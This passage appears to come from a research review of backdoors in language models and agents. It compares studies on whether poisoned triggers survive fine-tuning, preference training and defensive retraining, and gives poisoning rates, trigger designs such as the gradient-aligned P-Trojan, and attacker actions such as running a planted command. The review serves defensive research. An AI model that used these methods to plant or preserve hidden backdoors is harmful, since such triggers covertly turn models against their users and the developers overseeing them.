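Souly and colleagues say that they did not test realistic post-training (the stages after pretraining) and that earlier findings are inconclusive. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they inserted the backdoors after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data in 2024. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang's backdoors that made the model produce gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while most of those that made it comply with harmful requests did not. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues for the broader claim that all these effects can survive, at poisoning rates of 0.1% to 0.01%.

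### A backdoor that preference training switches off

Sanderson and colleagues tested a backdoor inserted during supervised fine-tuning. They trained four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed the model refusing a harmful request. Poisoning 2% of these refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Further training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, reduced the attack's success rate to near zero in all four models.

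The attack worked again if the attacker also poisoned the preference data. With about 22 poisoned refusals in the first stage, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in at most 1% of the DPO pairs brought attack success close to 100%. For the smallest model, an attacker who poisoned only the DPO data had to swap 2% of the pairs to reach 100%. With PPO, swapping 5% of the pairs had a meaningful effect only when the attacker had also poisoned the first stage.

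Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor but does not remove it. Similarly, image classifiers can relearn a backdoor after a repair that seemed successful.

### From film reviews to code and mathematics

Users who download a finished model often fine-tune it again for their own tasks. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked several backdoors through two rounds of such fine-tuning in three small models: the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

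In the data-poisoning attacks, the attacker fine-tuned each model to label film reviews as positive or negative. Each poisoned review ended with the trigger and was paired with the answer "sorry, I cannot answer that." Cui and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 40%, or 2,000 samples, far more than in the pretraining study. The user then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews, and after that on school mathematics and short programming tasks.

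They compared four kinds of backdoor:

- **BadNet** uses a fixed string of rare tokens as the trigger, with ordinary poisoned data.
- **BadNet-CE** also poisons data, but first searches for trigger tokens that make the attacker's answer as likely as possible.
- **BadEdit** changes the model's weights directly, using 15 prompts.
- **P-Trojan** searches for trigger tokens whose training gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the clean task, so that clean training reinforces the backdoor.

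The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | BadNet | 100 | 70 | below 30 |
| Qwen 0.5B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Qwen 0.5B | BadEdit | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| Qwen 0.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 1B | BadNet | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 1B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 77 | 29 |
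| Llama 1B | BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama 1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 1.5B | BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B | BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen 1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The ordinary backdoor mostly disappeared, and in the two larger models, training on the clean reviews alone was enough to cause this. The BadNet-CE trigger worked perfectly at release but still faded. In the largest model, it recovered slightly, from 4% to 17%, during the training on code and mathematics.

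Cui and colleagues describe BadEdit as highly persistent because its success rate hardly changed in the two larger models. But, as with the tissue samples, a model without a backdoor would also reach about 50% if the target was one of the two labels, and the study does not report that baseline.

P-Trojan's results are much clearer, but they depend partly on how the user trains the model, because methods that preserve an earlier skill can also preserve the backdoor. In the last round, the two larger models also trained on 2,000 clean reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. Without those reviews, attack success in Qwen 1.5B was 67% instead of 100%, and accuracy on reviews was 81% instead of 88%. Freezing part of the model also kept attack success at 100%, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming tasks, compared with about 46% without freezing.

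The gradients of the backdoor and the clean task had a similarity of 0.20 for the ordinary backdoor and 0.60 for P-Trojan, where 1 means the same direction. This fits Cui and colleagues' explanation, but two triggers are too few to establish how persistence depends on similarity. P-Trojan also kept working when the user reversed the order of the two rounds, with attack success at 98% after both. A detection program recognised 99% of the prompts with the trigger but wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

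### Four outcomes in agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or delete files. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied what happens to a backdoor in an agent when a defender adds a second one. The defender knows only the new trigger and hopes that the new backdoor will displace the old one. This test differs from fine-tuning on ordinary clean data.

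All the experiments used Qwen3-8B. The triggers were the user's location, the user's network address, the language of the request and a very formal style. The attacker's actions included transferring money and deleting a file. Huang and colleagues also trained the agent to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", whenever it recognised a trigger. This let them measure separately whether the agent recognised the trigger and whether it carried out the attacker's action.

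They ran 115 experiments. In 15, the second backdoor did not work, which left 100 for the comparison.

| Outcome | What the original trigger does afterwards | Rule | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The agent neither reliably recognises it nor carries out the original action | Action in under 5% of tests, phrase in under 50% | 56 |
| Rerouting | The agent still recognises it but no longer carries out the original action | Action in at most 5%, phrase in at least 50% | 19 |
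| Partial survival | It sometimes causes the original action | Between the other outcomes | 10 |
| Persistence | It still causes the original action | Action in at least 50% | 15 |

As the name "rerouting" suggests, the old trigger can now cause the new action, but it did so at least half the time in only eight of the 19 runs. In the other 11, the agent usually recognised the trigger but carried out the new action less often or not at all.

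The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. The old trigger was also more likely to cause the new action, doing so at least half the time in six of ten rerouted runs with triggers of the same type, but in two of nine with different types. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second round of training overwrites a shared link between the recognition phrase and the action. But the pattern may depend on how they built the experiment, because they gave all triggers of one type the same phrase, and a real attacker would have no reason to make the agent announce its trigger.

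The source of the poisoned examples also mattered. Huang and colleagues had generated them with another language model, Kimi-K2.5. They rebuilt five of the most persistent backdoors with examples from Qwen3.7-Max. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the second backdoor erased four of the five. Some of this may be chance, because they had selected the five for their unusual persistence. Neither the kind of malicious action nor the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA reliably predicted the outcome.

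The defender's last step is to remove the second backdoor by training on examples that pair its trigger with a harmless response. This usually weakened the original backdoor as well. When the examples showed the agent simply doing the user's task, the rate of the original action fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they showed the agent announcing the trigger and refusing the malicious action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18. But most of these runs involved original backdoors that had not fully persisted, so the results are weaker evidence about the most persistent ones.

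When an attacker had inserted several backdoors in a model, adding another erased only 28 of 78 original ones (36%). But if the defender knew one original trigger and trained against it, 52 of 60 others in the same models also fell below 5%. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) looks for the same effect in models with eight backdoors, including ones that switch the output to French or to capital letters. It removes one at a time and measures what happens to the rest, as a step towards removing backdoors whose triggers are unknown.

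### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full sequence of later training stages, a question the 2025 pretraining study had left open. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on computer tasks, with rewards for correct solutions.

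The backdoor made the agent write a command that would run the attacker's program. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was a name that occurs naturally in file paths on the target's computer. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted an attack as successful if at least one try produced the command. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after the last stage, for the more effective kind of poisoned document.

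| Model size | Name in a file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The success rate for a single try is lower. If every prompt had the same chance p, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

and a result of 92.7% would require p to be about 8%. If some prompts work far more often than others, the average has to be higher than that. For the rare characters, the lowest possible average is about 0.35%.

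In the largest model, attack success with the file-path trigger barely changed in the later stages, from 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end. Before supervised fine-tuning, attack success was low because the model had not yet learned the format agents use. Clean training therefore made the backdoor usable, somewhat as fine-tuning did with the image encoders of Jin and colleagues. On ordinary prompts, the agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

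Clean DPO switched off a backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' study but had almost no effect in this one, although both studies took their preference data from the same Anthropic collection. Training on those data teaches a model to avoid harmful answers in conversation, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. The data probably contain little about commands on a computer. The studies also inserted their backdoors at different stages, so the content of the data may not be the only reason for the different results.

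Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be even more vulnerable, but their largest model has 4 billion parameters, and other studies do not show the same trend. Cui and colleagues found that the ordinary backdoor was weaker and faded faster in their two larger models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. They also found that attacks that edit weights lose much of their effect on modern open models.

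### Which explanations carry over from image classifiers

The best-supported explanation from image classifiers is that further training removes a backdoor only if the clean data affect the weights the backdoor uses. This also fits the language models, where clean data can oppose the attacker's output, as the English answers to German questions do. A classifier's clean data oppose it less, because the attacker's target label is the right answer for some of them.

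Other explanations remain untested in these language models. None of the studies checks whether the backdoor sits in neurons that stay inactive on clean text, as Liu and colleagues found in image classifiers. They also don't measure the backdoor loss along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights, which would show whether training stopped just before it removed the backdoor.

Min and colleagues found that image backdoors were harder to remove when they were created with fewer poisoned pictures. In the Llama test, by contrast, clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor however many samples were poisoned, but the test covered only one model and one behaviour.

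High learning rates erased many backdoors in image models but may do more damage in agents. When Huang and colleagues used high rates to insert backdoors with LoRA, six settings gave 100% attack success, but the agent could complete only 0 to 8% of its ordinary tasks. They did not test whether training on clean data at a high rate would remove a backdoor before doing similar damage.
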